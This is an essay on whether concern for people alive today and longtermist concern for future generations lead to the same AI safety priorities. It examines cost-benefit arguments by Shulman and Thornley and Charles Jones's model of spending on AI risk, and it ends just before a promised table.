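# Do concern for people alive today and concern for the long-term future lead to the same AI safety priorities?

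## The two moral views and the claim that they agree in practice

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of its researchers worry most about an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They fear that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, could cause one, perhaps soon.

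An AI that killed everyone alive today would also prevent all future generations from existing. Some people who work on AI safety care mostly about the deaths, and others mostly about the lost future. People in the field often claim that this difference doesn't matter in practice as long as the risk is high and near, because both groups should then want the same things done. Testing this claim requires being clear about what each group thinks a catastrophe would destroy and which decisions the two groups would have to agree on.

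### What each view counts as lost

On the present-person view, only a policy's effects on people who are already alive matter. If an AI system killed everyone next year, the total loss on this view would be about eight billion lives.

Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Strong longtermism is the stronger claim that the long-term future usually outweighs everything else. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a more exact version, in which the best options in today's most important decisions do far more good after the next hundred years or so than during them. Most longtermists therefore count all the later people who would never live, in addition to the eight billion deaths.

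In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines an Earth that supports ten billion people per century until it becomes uninhabitable a billion years from now, for a total of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future people. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup>, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. Their most cautious is 10<sup>14</sup>, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Even at 10<sup>14</sup>, future people would outnumber people alive today by 12,500 to one.

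The present-person view is the narrowest of the person-affecting views, which hold, broadly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and that a person who never exists cannot be worse off. Thornley sorts these views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the usual way. Presentists treat everyone not yet alive as extra. Necessitarians treat people as extra only if their existence depends on the choice at hand, so a child who will be born next spring whatever a government decides about AI counts fully.

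The two positions differ little over a few years, but necessitarianism becomes hard to apply over centuries, because any large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Thornley gives the example of choosing between creating Healthy, with a welfare of 100, and creating Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. "Narrow" views permit either choice, since Healthy and Unhealthy are different people and neither has to exist. "Wide" views treat the two as counterparts and require creating Healthy. The difference matters for AI because some bad outcomes leave a large population living in terrible conditions. Greaves and MacAskill argue that wide views count those outcomes as bad, much as longtermism does, and they reject narrow views as implausible because they cannot compare such futures.

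The view that extra people count for nothing also has trouble with miserable lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a button that would create a man named Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years without any happiness, and would affect nobody else. Pressing it is clearly wrong, yet on this view Zeke's suffering is no reason against it. Many philosophers therefore accept an asymmetry, in which a possible person's misery counts against creating them but their happiness doesn't count in favour. Anyone who accepts this asymmetry will want to avoid a universe full of suffering, even if an empty one doesn't trouble them.

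| View | Deaths of people now alive | Harm to people who will exist whatever we choose | Happy lives that never begin | Miserable lives that our choice creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-person view | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Necessitarian view | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Asymmetric person-affecting views | Counts | Depends on the version | Does not count | Counts |
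| Longtermism that values all future welfare | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### The argument for agreement

The best-known statements of the convergence claim are two 2022 blog posts addressed to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) argued that longtermism and a thoughtful concern with the near term lead to different conclusions only "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice". He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those dates, unaligned AI could kill a reader under fifty and everyone they know, which the reader can object to without holding any view about the distant future.

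Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, made the case from his own experience of working full-time on AI safety, having recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He doubted total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare), had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and did not really identify as a longtermist, but found that these disagreements had "basically no important implications" for what he did. He thought either of two empirical claims was enough to support most of the movement's conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. With eight billion people alive, those thresholds correspond to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. He put the AI risk at 10–20%.

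Neither author set the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. The chance that advanced AI kills everyone is high.
2. The danger is near enough that most people now alive would be among the victims.
3. Work that people can do now would lower the chance, at a cost that compares well with other ways of saving lives.
4. The work that best protects the living is also the work that best protects later generations.

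The size of the risk matters much more on the present-person view than on longtermism. A commenter under Alexander's post observed that a risk of one in a thousand over thirty years would still make AI one of the most important problems for a longtermist, perhaps the most important. The appeal to one's own survival works only if the risk is about one per cent or more, and the commenter thought the available arguments for a risk that high were brittle.

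On the present-person view, a catastrophe matters less the later it comes, because people alive today will die of other causes in the meantime. In one of Thornley's scenarios, humanity goes extinct a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its life. A longtermist would regard that as a calamity, but on the present-person view almost nothing has been lost. In less extreme cases, each decade before the catastrophe still leaves fewer of today's people alive, with fewer years to lose.

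Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. He thought anyone with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, so concern for people alive today would already favour the work. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, replied that this was far from obvious, and noted that Nanda's post contained no estimate of how far money or effort would reduce the risk. The omission matters because a 10% chance of extinction, however alarming, is a reason to fund a particular laboratory only if the laboratory's work will lower that chance, and some people in the field believe that careless safety work makes matters worse.

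Alexander looked for exceptions to the premise that the same work serves both aims. Longtermists might fund a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries, or a slow improvement in society's values. They might also rank a small chance of preventing extinction above a guaranteed benefit to people alive today. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and the choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty and removing a 1% chance of a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. Each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, so someone concerned only with the near term should be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander answered that such choices almost never arise. Most longtermists he knew expected AI either to end civilisation or to solve most of its problems within a century, so they focused on the same few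 decades as everyone else.

In a later exchange with Lifland, Alexander said that his longtermism, to the extent he had any, amounted to a feeling that extinction would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. This is a modest version of the longtermist premise, and it suggests that Alexander, one of the main defenders of the claim that the two views agree in practice, was not reasoning only from concern for people alive today.

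### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who has done most to popularise longtermism, replied in a comment on Alexander's post later that year. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everybody cared only about the next twenty years. He was more doubtful that the two outlooks agree about what is best to do. He said "maybe", but added that he personally did not think so, and called any such agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money and attention went into the work or as the evidence changed.

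The point about money rests on diminishing returns. The first billion dollars buys the best projects, and later billions buy worse ones. At some level of spending, the next project saves fewer present lives per dollar than malaria nets do, and a donor who cares only about people alive today should stop there. A longtermist has reason to keep funding projects well past that point. As a field's funding grows, two donors who agreed completely on supporting it could therefore come to disagree without changing their views.

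MacAskill also described three ways in which events might separate the groups. First, researchers might learn to make AI do what its developers intend, and someone might then use it to lock in bad values permanently. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way. Second, people without longtermist commitments might notice how much a successful AI could do for them personally, judge the risk small by comparison, and push to build it faster. Third, AI progress might slow, the near-term danger might recede, and people who had joined only to avoid being killed might leave.

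AI progress has not slowed, but the other two possibilities look more like the present. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) reports that longtermists in effective altruism have shifted towards AI risks other than extinction. Her possible causes include greater optimism about alignment and concern about how the United States is governed, though she suspects that social factors also played a part and is unsure how much weight to give the change. On speed, Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development largely because it would bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people alive today. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, an assumption made for the purposes of the paper,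 and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Barnett and Bostrom both start with the people Alexander wanted to protect, but they reach advice he did not anticipate.

### Four things to agree about

Part of the dispute comes from treating different decisions as one. Two people can agree that AI risk deserves attention but disagree about nearly every decision that follows.

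The convergence claim is strongest in its least demanding form, which is that both views place preventing an AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems. Carl Shulman and Thornley, for instance, have argued that concern for living citizens alone is enough reason for governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But this is weaker than claiming that AI is the most important problem. Nanda accepted that a reasonable person could believe his probabilities and still regard global poverty or factory farming as the bigger problem. A critic in the discussion of *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post, replied that this undermined his argument. If a person needs longtermism to move AI from high on the list to the top, then longtermism affects which career they should choose.

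The two views are less likely to agree on how to rank projects. On the present-person view, raising a disaster's death toll from 80% of humanity to 81% is exactly as bad as raising it from 99% to 100%, because each step kills another 80 million people. For a longtermist, the step to 100% is far worse, because the surviving 1% could have rebuilt. Longtermists therefore see much more value in refuges and recovery plans. Nanda admitted in the forum discussion that, by longtermist standards, work on disasters in general might be less efficient than work aimed strictly at existential risk, "but maybe only 3-30x". A thirtyfold difference is large, but it probably overstates the problem for AI, since an AI takeover seems likely to kill nearly everyone or nearly no one, whereas a pandemic could easily stop partway. The two views may differ more over AI outcomes that kill few people but never end,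 such as a permanent dictatorship.

The two views also differ on how much to spend. A safety programme that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. That is good value by the standards of a rich country's government, which may spend millions of dollars to prevent one death, but poor value for a donor who could save a child from malaria for about $4,500. If future people are counted too, using the lowest estimate in Greaves and MacAskill, the same programme costs about $10 per life. The programme is worthwhile by some standard on both views, but they differ widely on how many more like it to fund. Thornley (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, concludes that if such views are true, effective altruists are probably spending far too much on existential risk, and that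 if they are false, the world is probably spending far too little. Even strong longtermists may see a limit to this spending. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether their thesis would still hold in a world that already devoted 10% of its income to the best long-term projects.

The two views can disagree about how fast to develop AI. Delay harms people alive today in a way that it does not harm the species, because people die while they wait. A commenter on Alexander's post gave a deliberately extreme example. Suppose an AI that would make life wonderful has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, and waiting a hundred years would cut that chance to one in a quadrillion. Someone who cares about people alive today would switch it on now, because almost all of them will be dead in a hundred years, while a longtermist, according to the commenter, would wait.

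In that example, the longtermist's choice depends on the size of the future. Waiting lowers the chance of extinction by almost exactly one in a trillion. If 10<sup>24</sup> future lives are at stake, waiting saves a trillion lives in expectation, far more than the eight billion people who would miss the benefits. If only 10<sup>14</sup> are at stake, it saves a hundred, and the longtermist should switch the machine on too. At realistic levels of risk the results are different again, and depend on how quickly safety work lowers the danger and how much a successful AI would extend the lives of people alive today.

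## A ten-year government programme against catastrophes

Governments already have standard methods for deciding how much to spend on protecting their citizens from unlikely dangers. If concern for people alive today justifies serious work on AI risk, that work should be worth funding by those methods. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2025) apply them to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the programme is worth its cost even if future generations do not matter, and that longtermists would gain little by asking a government for more.

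Shulman and Thornley posted a first version on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023 and reissued it as a Global Priorities Institute working paper in 2024. The final text came out in September 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues and published by Oxford University Press. Between the first and final versions, Shulman and Thornley updated the population figures but kept the same costs and main risk estimates, which therefore date from 2023 or earlier.

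### From a risk to a sum of money

The calculation starts from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's AI figure combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. His nuclear figure covers any full-scale war, including wars from which humanity would recover. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, mostly through famine.

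If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The risk of a global catastrophe over the century is therefore about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. A global catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nearly nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the average to about 1%. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

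The even spread is a simplification, and Shulman and Thornley note that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away. It now looks more likely that their estimate of AI risk for this decade, about 1%, is too low. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years would put it much higher.

Shulman and Thornley expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their argument depends mostly on the second number, which they support with a thought experiment. They consider a huge collection of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which seems fair, but their claim is a judgement that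 they do not derive from the effects of particular projects.

To compare lives with dollars, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, the sum that governments use to value preventing one expected death. Economists work it out from what people will pay for small gains in their own safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Some researchers ask people what they would pay, and others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The main method in the United States is to look at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. With all of these methods, the figure reflects people's concern for their own survival and leaves out the interests of future generations.

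For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the $7 million figure. Cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion.

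Agencies also discount future benefits, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. At 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance, a benefit ten years away is worth about half as much as the same benefit today. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Discounting then reduces the benefit's value to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion.

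About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and the rest to people born later. On the present-person view, only that 80% counts, and it is worth about $517 billion. The programme's benefits would still exceed its cost, but by less than a third.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which they say puts the ratio of benefits to costs at over 5. With the central value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate as well, their ratio rises to over 20. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, which would double even the most cautious ratio if costs stayed the same.

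| Cut in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

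The discount rate has become a political matter. Federal guidance issued in 2023 set a default rate of 2%, which would raise the cautious ratio from 1.6 to 2.6. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, which recommends 3% and 7%. OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% in its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. An American agency today could therefore realistically use 7%, the highest rate in the calculation.

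The test also excludes everyone outside the United States, although they matter equally on the present-person view. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 per life.

### AI's small share of the budget

Very little of the money would go to AI. The largest item is the Biden administration's plan for pandemic preparedness, which would cost about $176 billion over ten years. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens, would cost $122 billion. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and AI. The AI money would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on understanding how they work, as well as the design of rules and institutions to govern them. The items total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round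 up to $400 billion.

AI therefore gets about 3% of the itemised budget and biological measures about 94%, although AI makes up more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. Shulman and Thornley estimate only the programme's overall effect, so a reader could accept their conclusion while believing that the AI component achieves nothing.

Their method shows how much the AI spending would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. If a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI spending pays for itself once it lowers the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. With an AI risk of about 1% this decade, the spending would have to remove roughly one part in 700 of that risk. The whole programme would have to remove about one part in thirty of the combined risk to justify $400 billion. AI safety therefore looks like a better buy than the programme as a whole, as long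 as the work does reduce the risk.

The evidence for the AI spending is weaker, however. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures by pointing to past pandemics. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a probability of about 1% a year. Lowering that probability by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no such record for AI disasters, so the case for the AI spending depends on forecasts of something that has never happened.

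Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, raised a related problem in the forum discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to judge each additional dollar, but Shulman and Thornley had tested the package as a whole. If the average project only just passes, some projects probably fail, and a government following the rules would fund a smaller programme. Ord added that agencies tend to frown on large spending decisions that depend on such speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that the point about additional dollars was important, but replied that the main calculation was cautious at every step and that each measure would plausibly pass by itself under more reasonable assumptions. The low threshold for AI supports his reply, at least for the first $10 billion.

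### The charge that longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley also use the calculation to make a political argument. They think governments cannot use the best-known longtermist argument, that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. That argument "overshoots" because it supports not only more spending on preventing catastrophes but also extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

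Even on the most cautious population estimate in Greaves and MacAskill, 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation. If a government valued each of them at $7 million, it should be willing to pay $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against presenting governments with this kind of calculation, which counts future people among the benefits but takes its price per life from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

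Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took the longtermist premise seriously. It could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and funding for parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would also deprive people of new cures. Voters would remove a government that tried this, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose such a policy even if it were feasible.

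Ord rejected the charge. Many moral views, he said, treat extinction as especially bad without counting potential people. Someone might, for example, feel obliged not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. And believing that people matter equally whenever they live need not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing that people matter equally wherever they were born. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force some people to give up for the benefit of others. He pointed to his own advice that the world spend at least a hundred times more on existential risks than it did, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target. He thought this was close to what Shulman and Thornley recommended, since $400 billion was about 2% of a year's American output.

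Thornley replied that the charge applied only to the argument from the number of future lives. He accepted that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but said they give a government little help in setting a budget, because they include no threshold for how much risk a project must remove per billion dollars spent. He also pointed out that the $400 billion would be spread over ten years. That is about 0.2% of American output a year, a fifth of the share in Ord's longer-term target, though Thornley thought that target was a good one.

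Ord seems right that longtermism does not have to be extremely demanding. But the limits he describes come from other moral principles, and two longtermists who accept such limits could still disagree about whether to spend 1% or 10% of income. Cost-benefit analysis produces a definite figure, but only because it ignores future people except to the extent that present citizens care about them.

### Whether a longtermist government would achieve much more

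Shulman and Thornley admit that a strong longtermist would choose a different programme from theirs in three ways. First, a strong longtermist would fund pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Second, they would spend much more overall, including on projects that fail the cost-benefit test. Third, for any given budget, they would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save present lives but a less efficient way to protect the distant future, though a war could still leave humanity more exposed to other dangers.

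Despite these differences, they claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. One reason is that the most effective projects, including AI safety research, pass the cost-benefit test anyway. When they wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so the first large increase in funding could go to very good projects. The extra projects that a longtermist government would fund would be much less effective per dollar.

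The other reason is that each project reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, to 0.5%. But if the network already exists, safer research cuts the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.5% to 0.25%. Shulman and Thornley expect the projects that pass the cost-benefit test to reduce the benefit of the remaining ones in the same way.

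This effect is large in the example because the first measure removes half the risk. By the paper's own estimates, the ten-year programme would reduce a 1.85% risk by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, which is 5% to 27% of it. If later projects each remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, the programme would make them only 5% to 27% less effective. A full cost-benefit policy might fund more than this programme and so reduce the later projects' effect further, but the example gives no reason to think that they would achieve almost nothing.

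Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap between the two policies with a graph that plots projects by present lives saved and existential risk removed per dollar. They say the positions are provisional and the graph is not to scale. "Almost as much" is therefore their judgement of how good the remaining projects are, not a calculated result. A model of spending on AI risk by the economist Charles Jones allows a numerical test.

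Even if the two policies leave the world with nearly the same level of risk, a longtermist may care a great deal about the difference, and a strong longtermist would consider it more important than almost anything else the government does. For example, an AI project that costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 330 American lives in expectation. Even at the current $14.2 million per life, with no discounting, saving them is worth less than $5 billion, so the project fails the cost-benefit test. If future lives were also counted, its benefits would far exceed its cost.

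The gap is also wider outside the United States. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth as many people to protect, and that its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the central American figure. The same package would therefore bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit. Even a benefit-to-cost ratio of 20 to 1 in the United States would become 0.8 to 1 in Britain, so its government would reject the package.

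Thornley answered that countries could share the cost, since a safer world benefits all of them. He was encouraged by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. American analysts had found that the United States would gain by acting alone and would gain more if others joined. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them would weaken the claim that nobody needs to go beyond cost-benefit analysis. AI may be less exposed to this problem than pandemic monitoring because its share of the package costs so little. If the British government paid the whole $10 billion, the money would have to cut the decade's risk by about one in 2,600 to pass a cost-benefit test, using the cautious American assumptions scaled down by Ord's factor of 25. This is much more demanding than the American test, but it is not absurd to hope that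 the spending could meet it.

### Refuges and what citizens will pay for other people

The two concerns are hardest to reconcile over refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Longtermists value the chance to rebuild, but a refuge would save at most a small fraction of the people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

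Shulman and Thornley try to close this gap with what they call altruistic willingness to pay. Besides paying to protect themselves, people will pay to uphold their moral commitments to wild places, animals, foreigners or future generations. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have argued that agencies should count these sums too. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed a rule on access for disabled people. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the rule.

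If the average American would pay $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them, given a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges. Over ten years the total would be $16.5 billion, more than their whole budget for AI. They leave it to longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens that such goods are worth paying for, and they want the government to fund these goods only to the extent that citizens are persuaded.

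Shulman and Thornley answer two objections. The first is that economists sometimes exclude concern for other people from these calculations, because a person who cares about a neighbour's benefits should also care about the neighbour's taxes, and the two cancel out. This does not apply to future generations, because they will not pay the taxes for refuges built now. The second objection is that people who want refuges should give to charity. They reply that many people are willing to contribute only if others do too, and that a government can guarantee this.

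Some evidence suggests that persuasion could work. In one survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, agreeing with a statement in a survey is much easier than paying a tax every year, and no survey supports the illustrative $5 figure.

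Altruistic willingness to pay also gives the convergence claim less support than it may seem to. The refuges would be funded because some present citizens hold longtermist values, and someone who cared only about people alive today would still see little reason to build them. This disagreement about refuges may matter less for AI, since a shelter would probably offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that could search for survivors.

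Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to commit to this policy in politics, including in private lobbying, and to keep to it after governments have funded everything that passes. They think longtermists owe this to fellow citizens with different preferences. They also think that people who suspected longtermists of planning to impose heavy burdens would shut them out of politics, which would be worse for present and future generations. A longtermist who took this advice would support the same government budget as someone concerned only with people alive today, but as a political compromise, and would still think the ideal budget much larger.

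## A share of national income for reducing AI risk

Shulman and Thornley tested a single programme with a fixed budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked what share of national income a country should spend to stop AI from causing human extinction. Counting only people alive today and assuming a 1% risk, he estimated about 16% of GDP a year for ten years, which is more than almost any longtermist has asked for. But his model contains a mismatch of units, and correcting it reduces the figure to zero under the same assumptions. After the correction, whether a country also counts future generations makes a large difference to how much it should spend when the risk is low, and a much smaller difference when the risk is high.

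### From Covid to a rule for spending

Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If people accepted such a large loss to limit a smaller danger, a comparable effort to reduce AI risk may be worthwhile.

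Jones admits that the comparison has limits and that 4% was not necessarily the right amount to give up. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them. The comparison also doesn't show how much spending would reduce AI risk. Staying at home clearly reduces infections, but nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

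The value of a statistical life gives a more direct argument. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the whole risk. Jones used the calculation again in a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and called it incomplete for that reason.

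His model adds the missing piece. A typical citizen divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a period. The best division satisfies this rule:

amount spent ÷ amount consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption per person, is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000. Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, both of which he considers low, and gets 1.8% of GDP.

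### The published results

In the baseline of Jones's full model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. Jones also reduces the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 122, because the typical citizen will be ten years older when the danger arrives and he discounts later benefits by 1% a year.

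With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It falls to 10.2% if the danger is twenty years away, because the country has longer to spread the cost.

More effective safety work can reduce the share of GDP worth spending on it. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share would fall from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the country could remove most of that risk for less money.

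Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

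These results give no weight to future generations. Jones tests a modest form of altruism by adding one future generation as large as the present population, with each member counting twice as much as a present adult because a newborn has a whole life ahead. The best share at baseline then rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the average across the random runs rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. But raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, without altruism, increases the average slightly more, to 20.7%. In his simulations, a disagreement about the size of the risk can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about whether to count the next generation.

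### The mismatch of units

The spending in Jones's baseline result far exceeds the value of its benefits, by his own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years totals about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 60% of one year's GDP.

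The error comes from mixing two units of income. Jones uses GDP over the whole ten-year period to calculate how well spending works, but a single year's consumption to value a life. This makes the benefit of spending look ten times as large as it should be relative to the cost. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same error and should be 0.18% for a ten-year period.

Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the same assumptions. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would bring people alive today a benefit worth only 42 cents.

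This shows that a 1% risk is too low to justify the spending if money reduces risk only as well as Jones assumes, not that AI safety is a bad investment. Because the benefit is proportional to the risk, his published results for present people over a ten-year period are correct for a risk ten times higher. The mismatch grows with the length of the period, so the 10.2% result for a danger twenty years away is correct for a risk twenty times higher. Spending 15.8% of GDP is best when the risk is 10%, and spending 8.3% is best when it is 5%, the lower of the two median estimates in the survey he cites.

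### The two views on the same equation

Jones does not compare the present-person view with a strongly longtermist one, but his equation for the best level of spending, equation 6 in the paper, makes this possible. With his baseline numbers, it reduces to

2<sup>10*s*</sup> = 4.23 × (1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>

where *s* is the share of GDP spent each year. The 4.23 is what the first dollar of spending is worth in dollars, as published. It is proportional to the risk, so it falls to 1 when the risk is about 0.24%. Below that level the first dollar costs more than it saves, and someone who cares only about people alive today should spend nothing. With the units corrected, the 4.23 becomes 0.42 and the threshold rises to about 2.4%.

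Now suppose a longtermist considers the loss of all future generations ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. The total at stake is then eleven times as large, and so is the number on the right of the equation. The table gives the solutions for both views. Jones's paper does not include any of the longtermist figures.

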